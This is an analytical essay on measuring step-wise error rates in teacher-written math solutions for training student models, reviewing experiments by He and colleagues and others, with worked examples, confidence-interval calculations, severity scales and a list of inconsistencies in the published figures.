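A solution's error rate depends on how its writer divides the work into lines, even when the reasoning and the mistake stay the same. Solution A to the rectangle problem has one bad subtraction in six lines, a rate of 17%. If the writer had split each of the other five lines in two, for example by expanding the brackets on one line and collecting the terms on the next, the solution would have one error in 11 lines, or 9%. If the writer had instead combined lines 1 to 3 into one line and lines 4 to 6 into another, it would have one error in two lines, or 50%.

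Splitting up faulty text has the opposite effect. For the problem about the signs of four numbers, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo each wrote 12 steps, and He and colleagues marked eight of Llama's wrong but two of GPT-3.5-turbo's. Llama wrote a separate line for each of the four ways one number can be negative and each of the four ways three can be, and added up the terms wrongly in all eight. GPT-3.5-turbo covered one negative number in a single line and three in another, but it used five lines to make nearly the same statement about five fractions.

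If Llama had used one line per case, it would have had 2 errors in 6 steps, a rate of 33% instead of 67%. If GPT-3.5-turbo had used one line for the fractions, it would have had 2 errors in 8 steps, or 25% instead of 17%. Most of the difference between the two error rates comes from how the solutions were divided into steps.

A wrong step also counts only once, no matter how many mistakes it contains. Each of Llama's last four lines has both the wrong total and the wrong sign for the product of the four numbers. In their notes, He and colleagues mention only the total, but the error rate would be the same if they had noted both.

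Step counts matter even more when the problems differ in length. In a small sample, He and colleagues found an average of 1.36 wrong steps out of 13.08 in solutions to full problems, and 1.14 out of 5.96 in solutions to the easier subproblems. Dividing these averages gives pooled error rates of 10.4% and 19.1%. The rate is nearly twice as high for the subproblem solutions, although they contain slightly fewer errors on average. He and colleagues suggest that this higher rate may be one reason training on subproblems worked less well.

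That explanation assumes that the harm comes from the share of steps that are wrong, rather than the number of wrong steps in a solution. The difference in size between the sets, 67,328 subproblems and 42,274 full problems, also complicates the comparison. If every solution had a wrong answer and the sample averages held, the student would be trained on about 77,000 wrong steps in the subproblems and 57,000 in the full problems. The subproblems would then have more errors in total and per step, but fewer per solution.

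### Standard steps and error counts

One remedy is to divide every solution in the same way before labelling it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built VAIR, did this for *LSR-Ben*, a test of step judges in science and logic. They did so because their solutions came from 15 models with very different layouts. Some models wrote fragments that didn't form a complete inference, and others put several inferences into a long paragraph. The team instructed a language model, Qwen3-32B, to insert line breaks without changing the text.

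Sun and colleagues checked 360 of the results by hand and found that the steps were more even and fewer were logically incomplete. Qwen3-32B altered the wording in fewer than 1% of cases, and the researchers discarded any solution whose final answer had changed. For an error rate, it would be safer to discard every altered solution, since even a small change could correct an error in the original. A program can find altered solutions by comparing the two versions with their line breaks removed.

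New line breaks remove differences in layout but not in wordiness. If one teacher writes out every operation and another skips the easy ones, the first teacher's solution still has more steps. Rewriting all solutions at the same level of detail would fix this, but the labels would then describe text the student never sees. LSR-Ben also provides no evidence that the new divisions make error rates stable, because its annotators marked only the first wrong step in each solution.

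The other remedy is to report the average number of native errors alongside the rate. This average doesn't change when a writer splits correct algebra into more steps. It can still rise when a writer repeats a mistake on several lines, as Llama did, and it favours short solutions, which have fewer places to go wrong.

Kim, Cho and Han (2026), in *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation*, report figures that show why it is useful to have both the error rate and the number of wrong steps. They compared a small model's work on 50 algebra problems before and after training, counting a step as correct if it matched an official solution template. A sound step might not match, so this isn't quite the same as having no native error. Correct steps rose from 482 of 562 to 688 of 746, so the error rate fell by 45%, from 14.2% to 7.8%. The number of wrong steps fell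 by only 28%, from 80 to 58. The rate fell further because the trained model also wrote longer solutions. If the original 80 errors had been spread over 746 steps, the rate would have been 10.7%, so about half of the improvement in the rate comes from the extra steps.

Both remedies are worth using when the teachers have different styles. The count needs almost no extra work, because the labeller already has it.

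### Rates for wrong answers and for the whole set

The rates that He and colleagues measured cover only wrong-answer solutions. The rate for a whole supervision set combines them with a rate for right-answer solutions:

$$R = o\,R_{\text{wrong}} + (1-o)\,R_{\text{right}}$$

Here o is the outcome error rate, and R_wrong and R_right are the average step-wise error rates among solutions with wrong and right answers. Suppose R_wrong is 30% and R_right is 5%. A set in which 80% of the answers are wrong then has an overall step-wise error rate of 25%, and one in which 20% are wrong has a rate of 10%. If a developer filters out every wrong answer, the rate is 5% and no longer depends on R_wrong.

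For pooled rates, o has to be the share of steps that belong to solutions with wrong answers. If half of the solutions have wrong answers, and those solutions average 15 steps while the others average 10, they contain 60% of the steps.

The formula can be applied to the sets that He and colleagues mixed from correct and incorrect solutions. When they checked 60 of the correct solutions to full problems, 59 were complete, correct and detailed, so R_right was probably close to zero. They estimated R_wrong at 11.7% for GPT-4o-mini, the teacher in these experiments. Raising the share of wrong answers from 10% to 90% would therefore raise the error rate for the whole set only from about 1% to 11%. Changing the share of wrong answers had little effect on the student, which they attribute to the low share of faulty steps.

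For their other teachers, the right-answer solutions came from the same models as the wrong ones, and R_right is unknown. Its value has little effect on the overall rate, because more than 80% of the answers were wrong. For example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had 81.8% wrong answers and an R_wrong of 30.2%. The rate for its whole set would be 24.7% if R_right were 0% and 26.5% if R_right were 10%.

Answer matching can also put solutions in the wrong group. He et al. checked 60 supposedly incorrect solutions to full problems, and six failed the check, mostly because they were correct. A correct solution left among the wrong ones adds a zero to the average and makes the teacher's failures look milder. The labeller should move such solutions to the other group and adjust o to match.

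### Sorting errors by kind

The step-wise error rate doesn't measure how bad each wrong step is. Solution D, a new solution to the rectangle problem, finds the correct width of 5 cm and length of 13 cm in five sound lines. Its sixth line states that the area of a rectangle is always twice its perimeter, and gives 72. Like solution A, D has one native error in six steps. But A's error is a subtraction mistake that most readers would put down to carelessness, while D teaches a false rule about rectangles.

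*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) divides errors into logical and non-logical ones. Non-logical errors are slips in arithmetic or in copying a number, and all others are logical. To tell them apart, GPT-4o translates a solution with a wrong answer into a short Python program that follows the same reasoning. If running the program gives the right answer, the original error was non-logical; otherwise it was logical.

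For solution A, the program would subtract 3 from 18 correctly and end up with 65, so the error is non-logical. For solution D, it would get 72 again, because the false rule is part of the program.

GPT-4o receives the numbers from the problem but not the full text, because Shrestha and colleagues noticed that it tended to repair faulty logic when given the full question. They checked 200 classifications by hand, and 197 were right. The method works well on grade-school word problems, but it classifies whole solutions. A solution with one slip and one false rule counts as a logical error, and solutions with right answers are not examined. A developer who wants a severity score would have to classify each step.

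The two kinds of error aren't independent either. Shrestha and colleagues replaced the small numbers in the problems with ones in the millions, without changing the reasoning they required, and logical errors became more common in eight of the nine models. The largest increase was 14 percentage points, for Gemma 2 2B. Problems with large numbers can therefore make a teacher's logic look worse as well as its arithmetic.

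Sun and colleagues use more categories in LSR-Ben: false background knowledge, contradictions of facts in the problem, computational errors, logical errors and others. The mix varies widely by subject, with computational errors making up 46.5% of the first errors in chemistry solutions and 4.7% in biology. So two sets with the same error rate can contain quite different faults, which a table of error types would show.

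Automatic judges may distort such a table because they find some kinds of error more easily than others. GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning switched off, missed 43.2% of the computational errors in LSR-Ben and 16.5% of the logical ones. Correcting for a judge's mistakes therefore requires a separate hit rate for each kind of error.

### Errors and gaps in a proof

Proof graders often distinguish gaps in justification from critical errors, which are false claims or invalid inferences that break the argument.

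GPT-4o-mini's solution to the centroid problem has one of each. It reached an equation in which the positions of the triangle's corners, multiplied by three coefficients, add up to zero, then claimed that each coefficient must be zero. The claim is true and lacks only a justification: the coefficients themselves add up to zero, which for the corners of a real triangle forces each one to be zero. He et al. marked the step wrong because, in general, vectors in a plane can cancel even when their coefficients aren't zero.

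The solution then gives angle B as 90 degrees "after computation" but shows no computation. The correct angle is 60 degrees, so this is a critical error, but He and colleagues marked the step correct. They also accepted Llama's inference about the coefficients, which was no better justified than GPT-4o-mini's. By their labels, each solution has one wrong step in 11, an error rate of 9.1%. Counting the false angle instead of the gap leaves GPT-4o-mini's rate at 9.1%, and counting both raises it to 18.2%.

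Some uses don't require distinguishing gaps from false statements. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) have a model inspect its own solution and report where any errors are. If it reports an error, it revises the solution, for up to 30 rounds. A measure of training data does need to distinguish them, because a student that copies a gap is at least copying a true statement. I would be reluctant to give the two the same weight.

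### A scale with three bands

A severity score gives each native error j in solution i a weight c_ij between 0 and 1:

$$\text{severity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}$$

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary step-wise error rate. Kim and colleagues score each step from 0 to 10, with sound steps at 8 or above and errors in three bands. Subtracting the score from 10 and dividing by 10 turns it into a weight:

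| Kind of error | Examples | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Bad arithmetic, wrong sign, miscopied value | 6.0–7.9 | 0.21–0.40 |
| Reasoning | Misused theorem, missing case, ignored condition | 3.0–5.9 | 0.41–0.70 |
| Breakdown of logic | Invented theorem, circular argument, unjustified conclusion | 0–2.9 | 0.71–1.00 |

An error belongs in the top band if changing a single value would fix it, and in the bottom band if it has no mathematical basis. The subtraction error in solution A fits the top band, and a judge might give it 7. The invented rule in solution D fits the bottom band and might get 1. If every other line gets 10, A averages 9.5 and D averages 8.5. The two errors have weights of 0.3 and 0.9, so the severity scores are 5% for A and 15% for D, although both solutions have an error rate of 17%.

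Real errors can be harder to place on the severity scale. In the centroid problem, Llama wrote the law of cosines with angle B where the formula needs angle C. This could be a slip, since changing one letter makes the line true, but it could also be a misused theorem, since the corrected line no longer gives the angle the problem asks for. The scale also penalizes gaps heavily. GPT-4o-mini's claim about the coefficients is true, but it could count as an unjustified conclusion and score lower than an incorrect sum.

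Kim and colleagues designed their scores for choosing and weighting training data, and two of their rules make the scores less suitable for measuring native errors. The scores penalise steps that come after a solution departs from the correct one, so lines 5 and 6 of solution A would lose points for an inherited mistake. If both lines scored below 7, A would score lower than D, whose error comes in the last line.

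They also compare solutions by the sum of their step scores, not the average. A flawless six-line solution gets 60 points, but the 11-line version of solution A gets 107. A separate penalty applies to responses that exceed a token limit, but even the tightest limit, 1,000 tokens, leaves plenty of room for 11 lines.

The weights weren't tested in this work. Adding the step scores raised the student's accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, by 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that the scores carry useful information. But Kim and colleagues varied only the judges. They didn't compare the bands with a version that treats all errors equally, so the gain doesn't show that an invented theorem harms a student three times as much as a slip. Shrestha and colleagues and Sun and colleagues sort errors without weighting them. Until someone tests weights against training results, a table of error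 counts by type is more informative than a single weighted score.

### How precise a sample of 60 solutions is

He and colleagues publish one average for each teacher, with no figure for how much the 60 solutions varied. Their worked examples suggest that the variation was large. GPT-3.5-turbo's three solutions have rates of 50%, 16.7% and 50%, and Llama's have 28%, 66.7% and 9.1%. The standard deviations are 19 and 29 percentage points. Three examples are too few for a reliable estimate, but 25 points is a reasonable assumption. For a standard deviation s and a random sample of m solutions, the 95% margin of error is about

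$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} = 1.96 \times \frac{25}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

Llama's rate of 30.2% could then plausibly be from 24% to 36%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's 34.7% from 28% to 41%. If the two samples are independent, the margin for the difference between the rates is √2 times as large, or 8.9 points. The measured difference is only 4.5 points, so we can't tell from these samples which teacher has the lower rate. The gap between the best teacher (11.7%) and the worst (62.6%) is far too large for sampling error to explain.

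A researcher would need about 480 solutions from each teacher to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.5 points. Using the same problems for both teachers can reduce that number, because hard problems tend to raise both teachers' error rates. With 60 shared problems, the margin would be about 4 points if the two teachers' rates had a correlation of 0.8 across problems, and 6.3 points if the correlation were 0.5. It is unclear from He and colleagues' description whether their teachers' samples shared problems.

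Using the same problems for both teachers has a drawback when the sample contains only wrong answers. The sample can then include only problems that both teachers got wrong, so it leaves out those that only the weaker teacher got wrong.

Steps in the same solution aren't independent, since a misreading of the problem may make most of them wrong. Treating each step as a separate observation therefore makes the margin of error too small. Sixty solutions of 13 steps contain 780 steps, and with an error rate of 30%, the usual formula for a proportion gives a margin of 3.2 points, about half the margin calculated from the solutions. A safer method, which also works for pooled rates, is to draw 60 solutions at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate. After this has been repeated a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the results give the interval.

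For a whole supervision set, the margin combines the two groups:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{o^2 s_{\text{wrong}}^2}{m_{\text{wrong}}} + \frac{(1-o)^2 s_{\text{right}}^2}{m_{\text{right}}}}$$

Suppose 20% of the solutions have wrong answers, the standard deviation is 25 points for those and 10 for the rest, and someone reads 60 of each. The margin of error is 2.4 points. Most of it comes from the solutions with right answers, because they make up 80% of the set, so reading more of those would improve the estimate fastest.

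None of these margins covers disagreement about the labels, and a larger sample won't help if the same labeller makes the same choice every time.

### What to report with the rate

Anyone who publishes a step-wise error rate should state:

- how they divided the solutions into steps, and the average number of steps per solution
- which steps count as errors, including how they treated inherited errors, corrected mistakes and true claims without justification
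- whether the rate is an average per solution or a pooled rate
- the average number of native errors per solution
- whether the sample contains right answers, wrong answers or both, with a separate rate for each group and the outcome error rate of the whole set
- who or what judged the steps, how well the judge agreed with human labels, and whether the rate includes a correction for its mistakes
- the number of errors of each kind, and the weights behind any severity score
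- how many solutions they sampled and how they chose them, whether different teachers solved the same problems, and a 95% interval that treats whole solutions as the unit

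## Training experiments that compare step-wise and outcome error rates

An error rate for supervision data is useful only if it predicts what a student model learns. He et al. tested this when they introduced the step-wise error rate. They trained copies of one student model on supervision sets of different quality and compared the copies' scores on five tests. The student and its teachers date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current models, so the scores are out of date, but the experiments are still the main direct evidence for the measure.

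### Student, problems and tests

The student was Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. He and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 164,162 easier problems, from elementary school up to the lower levels of MATH, to give it basic mathematical skills. In each experiment, they then trained this base model on one supervision set for two passes, which took about an hour.

The hard problems came from five collections containing 181,198 problems in total. For each problem, the teacher wrote three solutions. If all three were right, He and colleagues dropped the problem, because they needed a wrong solution to swap in. This and other filters left 42,274 hard problems, each of which the teacher got wrong at least once in three attempts. More than half are Chinese school exercises.

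Each problem also needed a correct solution. If the teacher had written one in its three attempts, they used that. If all three had failed, a language model rewrote the reference solution in the style of the failed attempts, with instructions to stay within 20% of their average length. The rewriting was meant to keep the student from learning two different styles.

The 67,328 subproblems went through the same pairing. He and colleagues removed subproblems that lacked necessary information, took fewer than three steps to solve, or only changed the numbers in the original problem.

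The five tests vary in size and difficulty:

| Test | Problems | Level |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (subset) | 500 | High-school competition |
| SAT-Math | 220 | US college entrance |
| Olympic-Arena | 213 | Olympiad |
| JEE-Bench | 163 | Indian engineering entrance |
| Gaokao-Mathcloze | 118 | Chinese college entrance |

The students sampled each token instead of always taking the most likely one, so their answers were partly random. Nearly every published score equals a whole number of problems divided by the size of the test, which suggests one attempt per problem. In that case, a score of 45% on MATH has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, and a score of 41% on Gaokao-Mathcloze has one of about 9. These margins treat the problems as a random sample, so they are somewhat too wide for comparing two students on the same problems, but they don't include variation between training runs.

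### Adding wrong answers barely changed the scores

In the first experiments, He and colleagues raised the outcome error rate from 0 to 100% by replacing right solutions with wrong ones. These are the student's scores after training on hard problems at four of the eleven rates:

| Test | 20% wrong | 50% wrong | 80% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.4% | 47.8% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
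| SAT-Math | 58.2% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 58% |
| Olympic-Arena | 12.7% | 12.7% | 13.6% | 15% |
| JEE-Bench | 7.4% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 9% |
| Gaokao-Mathcloze | 39.0% | 44.1% | 40.7% | 41% |

Raising the share of wrong answers from 20% to 90% lowered the student's MATH score by 2.6 points and caused no clear drop on the other tests. Across all eleven rates, the best and worst MATH scores were 4.6 points apart.

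Even that 4.6-point spread could be chance. Suppose eleven equally good students take a 500-problem test, and each has a 45% chance of solving any given problem. Their best and worst scores would differ by about 7 points on average. The true figure is lower, because a student nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others, but 4.6 points is still unremarkable. The experiment shows that any effect of this teacher's wrong answers was too small for these tests to measure reliably, not that wrong answers are harmless.

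Wrong answers mattered more in the subproblems, where the MATH scores spread over 9.4 points. This is harder to put down to chance.

The student also improved more from training on hard problems than on subproblems, even when the hard problems had far more wrong answers. After training on hard problems with 90% wrong answers, it scored about 11 points higher on MATH and 16.9 points higher on Gaokao-Mathcloze than after training on subproblems with 10% wrong answers. On several tests, it also scored higher than after training on subproblems with no wrong answers.

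This last result is hard to explain with either the step-wise or the outcome error rate. A set of correct subproblem solutions has hardly any wrong steps. In the hard set with 90% wrong answers, roughly 10% of the steps are wrong, yet training on the hard set produced the better student. He and colleagues found a higher error rate in wrong subproblem solutions, but that can't explain this result because all the subproblem answers here are right.

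The problems themselves are a more likely explanation. The hard problems resemble the tests more than the subproblems do, since each subproblem covers only part of the work. The student also trained on more reasoning with the hard sets, roughly 550,000 steps at about 13 per solution, compared with 400,000 steps at about 6 per solution for the subproblems. So a step-wise error rate isn't a sound basis for choosing between sets of different problems. A fairer test is whether it predicts results when the problems stay the same.

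### Teachers with similar outcome error rates

For that comparison, He and colleagues had each of four more models write one solution to every hard problem: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GPT-3.5-turbo, and the March and August 2024 versions of Command-R. They trained the student on all of each model's solutions, right and wrong. They then compared each result with that of the GPT-4o-mini set closest in outcome error rate, which was the 80% set for Llama and the 90% set for the others.

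The table combines these results with each teacher's step-wise error rate among wrong-answer solutions. Except for the two MATH scores given to a decimal place, the students' scores are to the nearest point:

| Teacher | Outcome error rate | Step-wise error rate | MATH | SAT-Math | Gaokao-Mathcloze | Olympic-Arena | JEE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 11.7% | 44.8% | 58% | 41% | 15% | 9% |
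| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 81.8% | 30.2% | 34% | 52% | 25% | 8% | 9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.5% | 34.7% | 29% | 52% | 12% | 6% | 7% |
| Command-R, August | 87.7% | 40.0% | 32.8% | 49% | 12% | 6% | 7% |
| Command-R, March | 91.3% | 62.6% | 15% | 34% | 7% | 5% | 7% |

The differences on MATH are far too large to be chance. The August Command-R set had slightly fewer wrong answers than the GPT-4o-mini set, but the student trained on it scored 12 points lower. The student trained on the March Command-R set scored 30 points lower. The gap is even larger on Gaokao-Mathcloze, from 41% to 7%. On JEE-Bench, where no student solved more than about one problem in ten, the scores are too close to show anything.

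Differences in outcome error rate can't account for these gaps, because they are at most 2.3 points and much larger changes had little effect in the first experiments. The student trained on Llama's solutions also did worse than one trained on a GPT-4o-mini set in which every answer was supposed to be wrong. Outcome error rates therefore fail to predict results across these teachers.

It is less clear whether step-wise error rates predict the students' scores. He and colleagues describe a strong correlation but don't calculate it. On MATH, the correlation across the five teachers is −0.97, but nearly all of this comes from the best and worst teachers. Among the middle three, it is about −0.2.

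The order of those three also depends on the test. Based on step-wise error rates, GPT-3.5-turbo should have produced a better student than Command-R's August version. Its student scored 3 points higher on SAT-Math but about 4 points lower on MATH. If we leave out GPT-4o-mini, the outcome error rates put the other four MATH students in the right order, while the step-wise rates swap two of them. This is only weak evidence for the outcome rates, because a gap of 4 points on MATH could be luck, and so could the gap between the two teachers' step-wise rates, 34.7% and 40.0%, given samples of only 60 solutions.

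A teacher with few wrong steps produced a much better student than a teacher with many, though their outcome error rates were nearly the same. This comparison doesn't show that the step-wise error rate can rank teachers whose rates are close together.

The straight line falls by about 0.6 points of MATH accuracy for each point of step-wise error. Replacing all of the right solutions in the hard set with GPT-4o-mini's wrong ones would raise the set's step-wise error rate from near zero to about 12%, so the line predicts a loss of around 7 points. For the subproblems, whose wrong solutions had about 19% wrong steps in a small sample, it predicts a loss of around 11. The observed spreads were 4.6 points for the hard set and 9.4 for the subproblems. The comparison is rough, because a spread is the gap between the best and worst scores and not a steady decline, but the sizes are about right and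 the subproblems had the larger spread, as predicted. The flat results of the first experiments are therefore compatible with the idea that wrong steps do harm.

### Adding subproblems to the hard problems

He and colleagues next trained the student on hard problems and subproblems together. They mainly wanted to see whether subproblems help a student that already has the full solutions, which in principle contain the same information.

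For a hard set with 50% wrong answers, they compared three ways of giving the student more to work with:

| Training data | MATH | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 47.8% | 35.4% |
| Hard problems, with twice as many passes | 45.0% | 33.0% |
| Hard problems plus rephrased copies | 48.4% | 34.6% |
| Hard problems plus subproblems with 10% wrong answers | 48.6% | 36.0% |

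Adding subproblems gave the best average, though the differences are small. On MATH, it beat adding rephrased copies by one problem out of 500.

A second set of mixtures bears more directly on the step-wise error rate. Here the subproblems stayed the same, with 10% wrong answers, and only the teacher for the hard problems changed:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini (11.7% wrong steps) | Llama-3-70B-Instruct (30.2%) | Command-R, March (62.6%) |
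|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 46.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% |
| SAT-Math | 61.0% | 54.5% | 47.7% |
| Olympic-Arena | 19.2% | 12.2% | 5.2% |
| Gaokao-Mathcloze | 37.3% | 23.7% | 5.1% |
| JEE-Bench | 8.7% | 10.4% | 5.5% |

Scores fall as the error rate rises on every test except JEE-Bench, where Llama's student scored highest, by a difference of perhaps three problems out of 163.

These mixtures also show that adding bad solutions to the training data can make a student worse. He and colleagues report that the student trained only on subproblems with 10% wrong answers scored 11 points lower on MATH than the student trained on the hard set with 90% wrong answers, so it must have scored about 34%. Adding the March version's 42,274 solutions to those subproblems lowered the score to 24.6%. On Gaokao-Mathcloze, the same addition lowered the score from about 24% to 5.1%.

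Llama's solutions were closer to useless than harmful. A student scored about 34% on MATH with them alone, about 34% with the subproblems alone, and 31.2% with both. Adding GPT-4o-mini's solutions to the subproblems raised the score by about 13 points, although around 80% of those solutions had wrong answers. The three sets had similar outcome error rates, so a developer who used those rates to decide which sets to keep would have treated them almost alike.

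### Discrepancies in the published figures

Several figures in the paper disagree with one another, even in the last preprint version, from February 2025. Anyone who quotes the results should know about these in particular:

- **The 30% gap.** According to the abstract, sets with the same outcome error rate can lead to a 30% accuracy gap on MATH. This is the difference between 45% for GPT-4o-mini and 15% for the March version of Command-R, so it is 30 percentage points, and the outcome error rates are 90% and 91.3%. It is the largest of four comparisons. The others give gaps of about 9, 12 and 16 points. The introduction instead gives 12 points for "Command-R", which is the August version's result, but adds that the student did worse than one trained on subproblems, which the results section reports for the March version. The abstract that He and colleagues published in the conference proceedings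 keeps the figure of 30%.
- **The writer of the wrong solutions.** The section on building the sets names GPT-4o as the model that attempted the hard problems and GPT-4o-mini as the one that attempted the subproblems. The later experiments and an appendix name GPT-4o-mini for the hard problems too.
- **The March version's outcome error rate.** This is 91.3% in the comparison of teachers and 87.7% in the table of mixtures. The second figure belongs to the August version, so it is probably a copying error.
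- **One mixture with two sets of scores.** For hard problems with 80% wrong answers plus subproblems with 10%, one table gives 9.8% on JEE-Bench and 66.8% on SAT-Math. Another gives 8.7% and 61.0%. With one attempt at each of 163 problems, 8.7% isn't a possible score, whereas 9.8% is 16 problems.
- **A repeated column.** The scores for hard problems with 20% wrong answers plus subproblems with 10% are identical on all five tests to those for hard problems alone with 80% wrong answers. The second set matches a separate chart, so the scores for the mixture are probably wrong.
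- **The best mixture for SAT-Math.** The introduction credits the mixture with 50% and 10% wrong answers with the best results on tests including SAT-Math. It scored 61.0% there, but two other mixtures scored 63.2% and 62.3%.

The most serious question is which model generated the wrong solutions, because the whole comparison uses that teacher as its baseline. If GPT-4o generated the training solutions but the hand count covered GPT-4o-mini's, 11.7% isn't the error rate of the student's training set. GPT-4o-mini is the more likely source, since the worked examples and the table of step-wise rates both name it. The data and code that He and colleagues released may settle the question.

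The other discrepancies don't change the main results. JEE-Bench is still an exception, by one problem, if 9.8% replaces 8.7%, and the fall on SAT-Math is steeper if 66.8% replaces 61.0%. But the discrepancies are a reason for caution about any conclusion that depends on a difference of a few points.

### What else differed between the teachers

He and colleagues changed the teacher and observed that the step-wise error rate and the student's score changed together. Replacing one teacher with another also changes other features of the solutions, so this result doesn't show that the error rate is a strong indicator of quality, although they write on their project page, *Guide Through Complexity*, that their table of these rates "proves" it.

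Teacher skill is an obvious confounder. A stronger teacher makes fewer wrong steps, but it also picks better methods, explains more, and completes its solutions. Any of these could improve the student. With only five teachers, measures of almost any of these traits could correlate with student scores.

Solution length might also explain the differences in the students' MATH scores. The paper's appendix contains three worked examples per teacher, in which GPT-4o-mini and Llama averaged 16 steps per solution, Command-R's August version 13, GPT-3.5-turbo 11 and Command-R's March version 9. Apart from the tie between the first two, this order matches that of the students' MATH scores, which the step-wise error rates don't quite reproduce. Three examples per teacher are far too few to show that length matters, but the teacher comparison doesn't rule it out.

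Some solutions also have faults that the step error rate doesn't count. In the centroid problem, Command-R's August version stopped in the middle of an equation and never gave an angle. He and colleagues counted three of its 12 steps as wrong, or 25%, and noted separately that the solution was incomplete. A student model trained on many such solutions might learn to stop before the answer and lose marks on every test, regardless of what it had learned from the individual steps.

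Style is harder to judge. He and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions in the GPT-4o-mini sets to match the teacher's style, but made no such adjustment between teachers. They also used text embeddings to measure how similar 200 hard problems were to their subproblems, and found that rewriting the subproblems in the style of the full problems hardly changed the similarity. But this check covers only the questions, and the teachers differ in how they write solutions.

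The choice of problems also favours GPT-4o-mini, if it was the teacher. Many of its wrong solutions are to problems that it solved on another attempt, so they may be nearly correct. The other teachers were not used to choose the problems, and may have faced problems beyond their ability more often. Their sets would then really be worse, and the step-wise error rate should reflect that. But the selection makes the difference between GPT-4o-mini and the other teachers larger than it would be on a neutral set of problems.

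Good reference solutions can't be the main reason for GPT-4o-mini's lead, because its set with 100% wrong answers contains none, and the student trained on that set still beat Llama's student. They could have helped in the other GPT-4o-mini sets, where the right answers include rewritten reference solutions, some for problems the teacher never solved. The other teachers supplied their own right answers, which cover only problems they could solve and may contain flawed reasoning.

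He and colleagues propose the missing experiment as future work, which is to introduce more wrong steps into solutions from a single teacher. For example, a researcher could take a correct solution to each problem and make three versions with one, two and four native errors, carrying the consequences through to the end. If the last line is wrong in all three, they have the same outcome error rate but different step-wise rates, while their length, method and wording would be nearly the same. A fourth version could contain two errors that cancel, as in solution C to the rectangle problem, to test whether wrong steps do harm when the answer is right.

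If the students' scores fell steadily as the number of errors rose from one to four, that would be good evidence for the measure. If the scores hardly moved, skill or style would better explain the gaps between teachers. Planted errors differ somewhat from natural ones, so a null result wouldn't fully rule out an effect from errors that come from a misunderstanding.

No independent group seems to have repeated the teacher comparison. It would also be worth repeating with other student models, since every result here comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and one training method. Each run takes only about an hour, so a laboratory could train ten students on each teacher's solutions and estimate how much of a 4-point gap is due to chance. Labelling enough solutions to distinguish teachers with similar step-wise error rates would take longer.

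## Testing whether step errors or other features of the data matter

Because He and colleagues changed the teacher along with the step-wise error rate, we can't tell from their results whether wrong steps held the students back. Other groups have since trained students only on solutions with wrong answers, and these students often learned nearly as much as those trained on right ones. This may be because most of the steps were sound, the style suited the students, or the students didn't need the steps at all. If style matters most, developers should spend their time rewriting solutions instead of labelling errors.

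### Right and wrong answers from one teacher

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, kept the teacher the same. (They are a different team from the one that wrote the survey of fine-tuning.) They took 3,000 problems from DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers, and had Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, attempt each one 16 times. Answer matching sorted the 48,000 solutions into 22,222 with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They trained one copy of each student on each group, and these are the average scores on five mathematics tests:

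| Student | Before training | After right answers | After wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

The table shows results for the standard training loss. When results from a second version of the loss are included, students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers. The gap was also small when Google's Gemma3-12B-it was the teacher, and on tests of science, general knowledge and code.

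Training on the two sets worked almost equally well, even though their outcome error rates were 0% and 100%, so answer matching was a poor guide to their quality. That doesn't show that the step-wise error rate is a better guide, because Yu and colleagues didn't measure it. They note that many of the wrong solutions were nearly correct. In their example, the task is to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 and so on up to 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves 2008/4 = 502. The wrong solution writes each factor as (k + 1)/k but starts at k = 2 instead of k = 1. This is its one native error, and the rest follows from it, since the solution then cancels correctly and gets 503/2.

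If most of the 25,778 solutions were like this, the step-wise error rate would be low and would correctly predict a small gap. If many were as confused as solution B to the rectangle problem, the rate would be high and would wrongly predict a large one. Reading 60 solutions from each group would give a first indication of which is the case.

The two groups also differed in ways that could have hidden some harm. The wrong-answer group was 16% larger and contained more solutions to hard problems. If the teacher solved a problem in 15 of 16 attempts, that problem supplied 15 right solutions and one wrong one. A fairer comparison would use one right and one wrong solution to each problem.

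Another of their experiments makes the difference in difficulty less worrying. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on just 444 problems that it had already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. It improved about as much as it did with 3,000 randomly chosen problems. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining an argument over many lines, and don't need every fact in the solution to be right.

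They also tested students on the problems in the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from about 13% to 34.6% after training on wrong answers alone, compared with 36.4% after training on right ones. The first student had seen only wrong answers to these problems, so its score would have fallen if it had memorised those answers. But the teacher may have made different mistakes in different attempts at the same problem, and a student is less likely to memorise mistakes that vary.

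Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, also report that solutions with wrong answers helped, but their evidence is much weaker. They mainly wanted to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which they trained on 1,000 of its own solutions. When they kept only the 421 solutions with right answers, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 43.3% on AIME25 and from 53.3% to 33.3% on HMMT25, two US contests from 2025.

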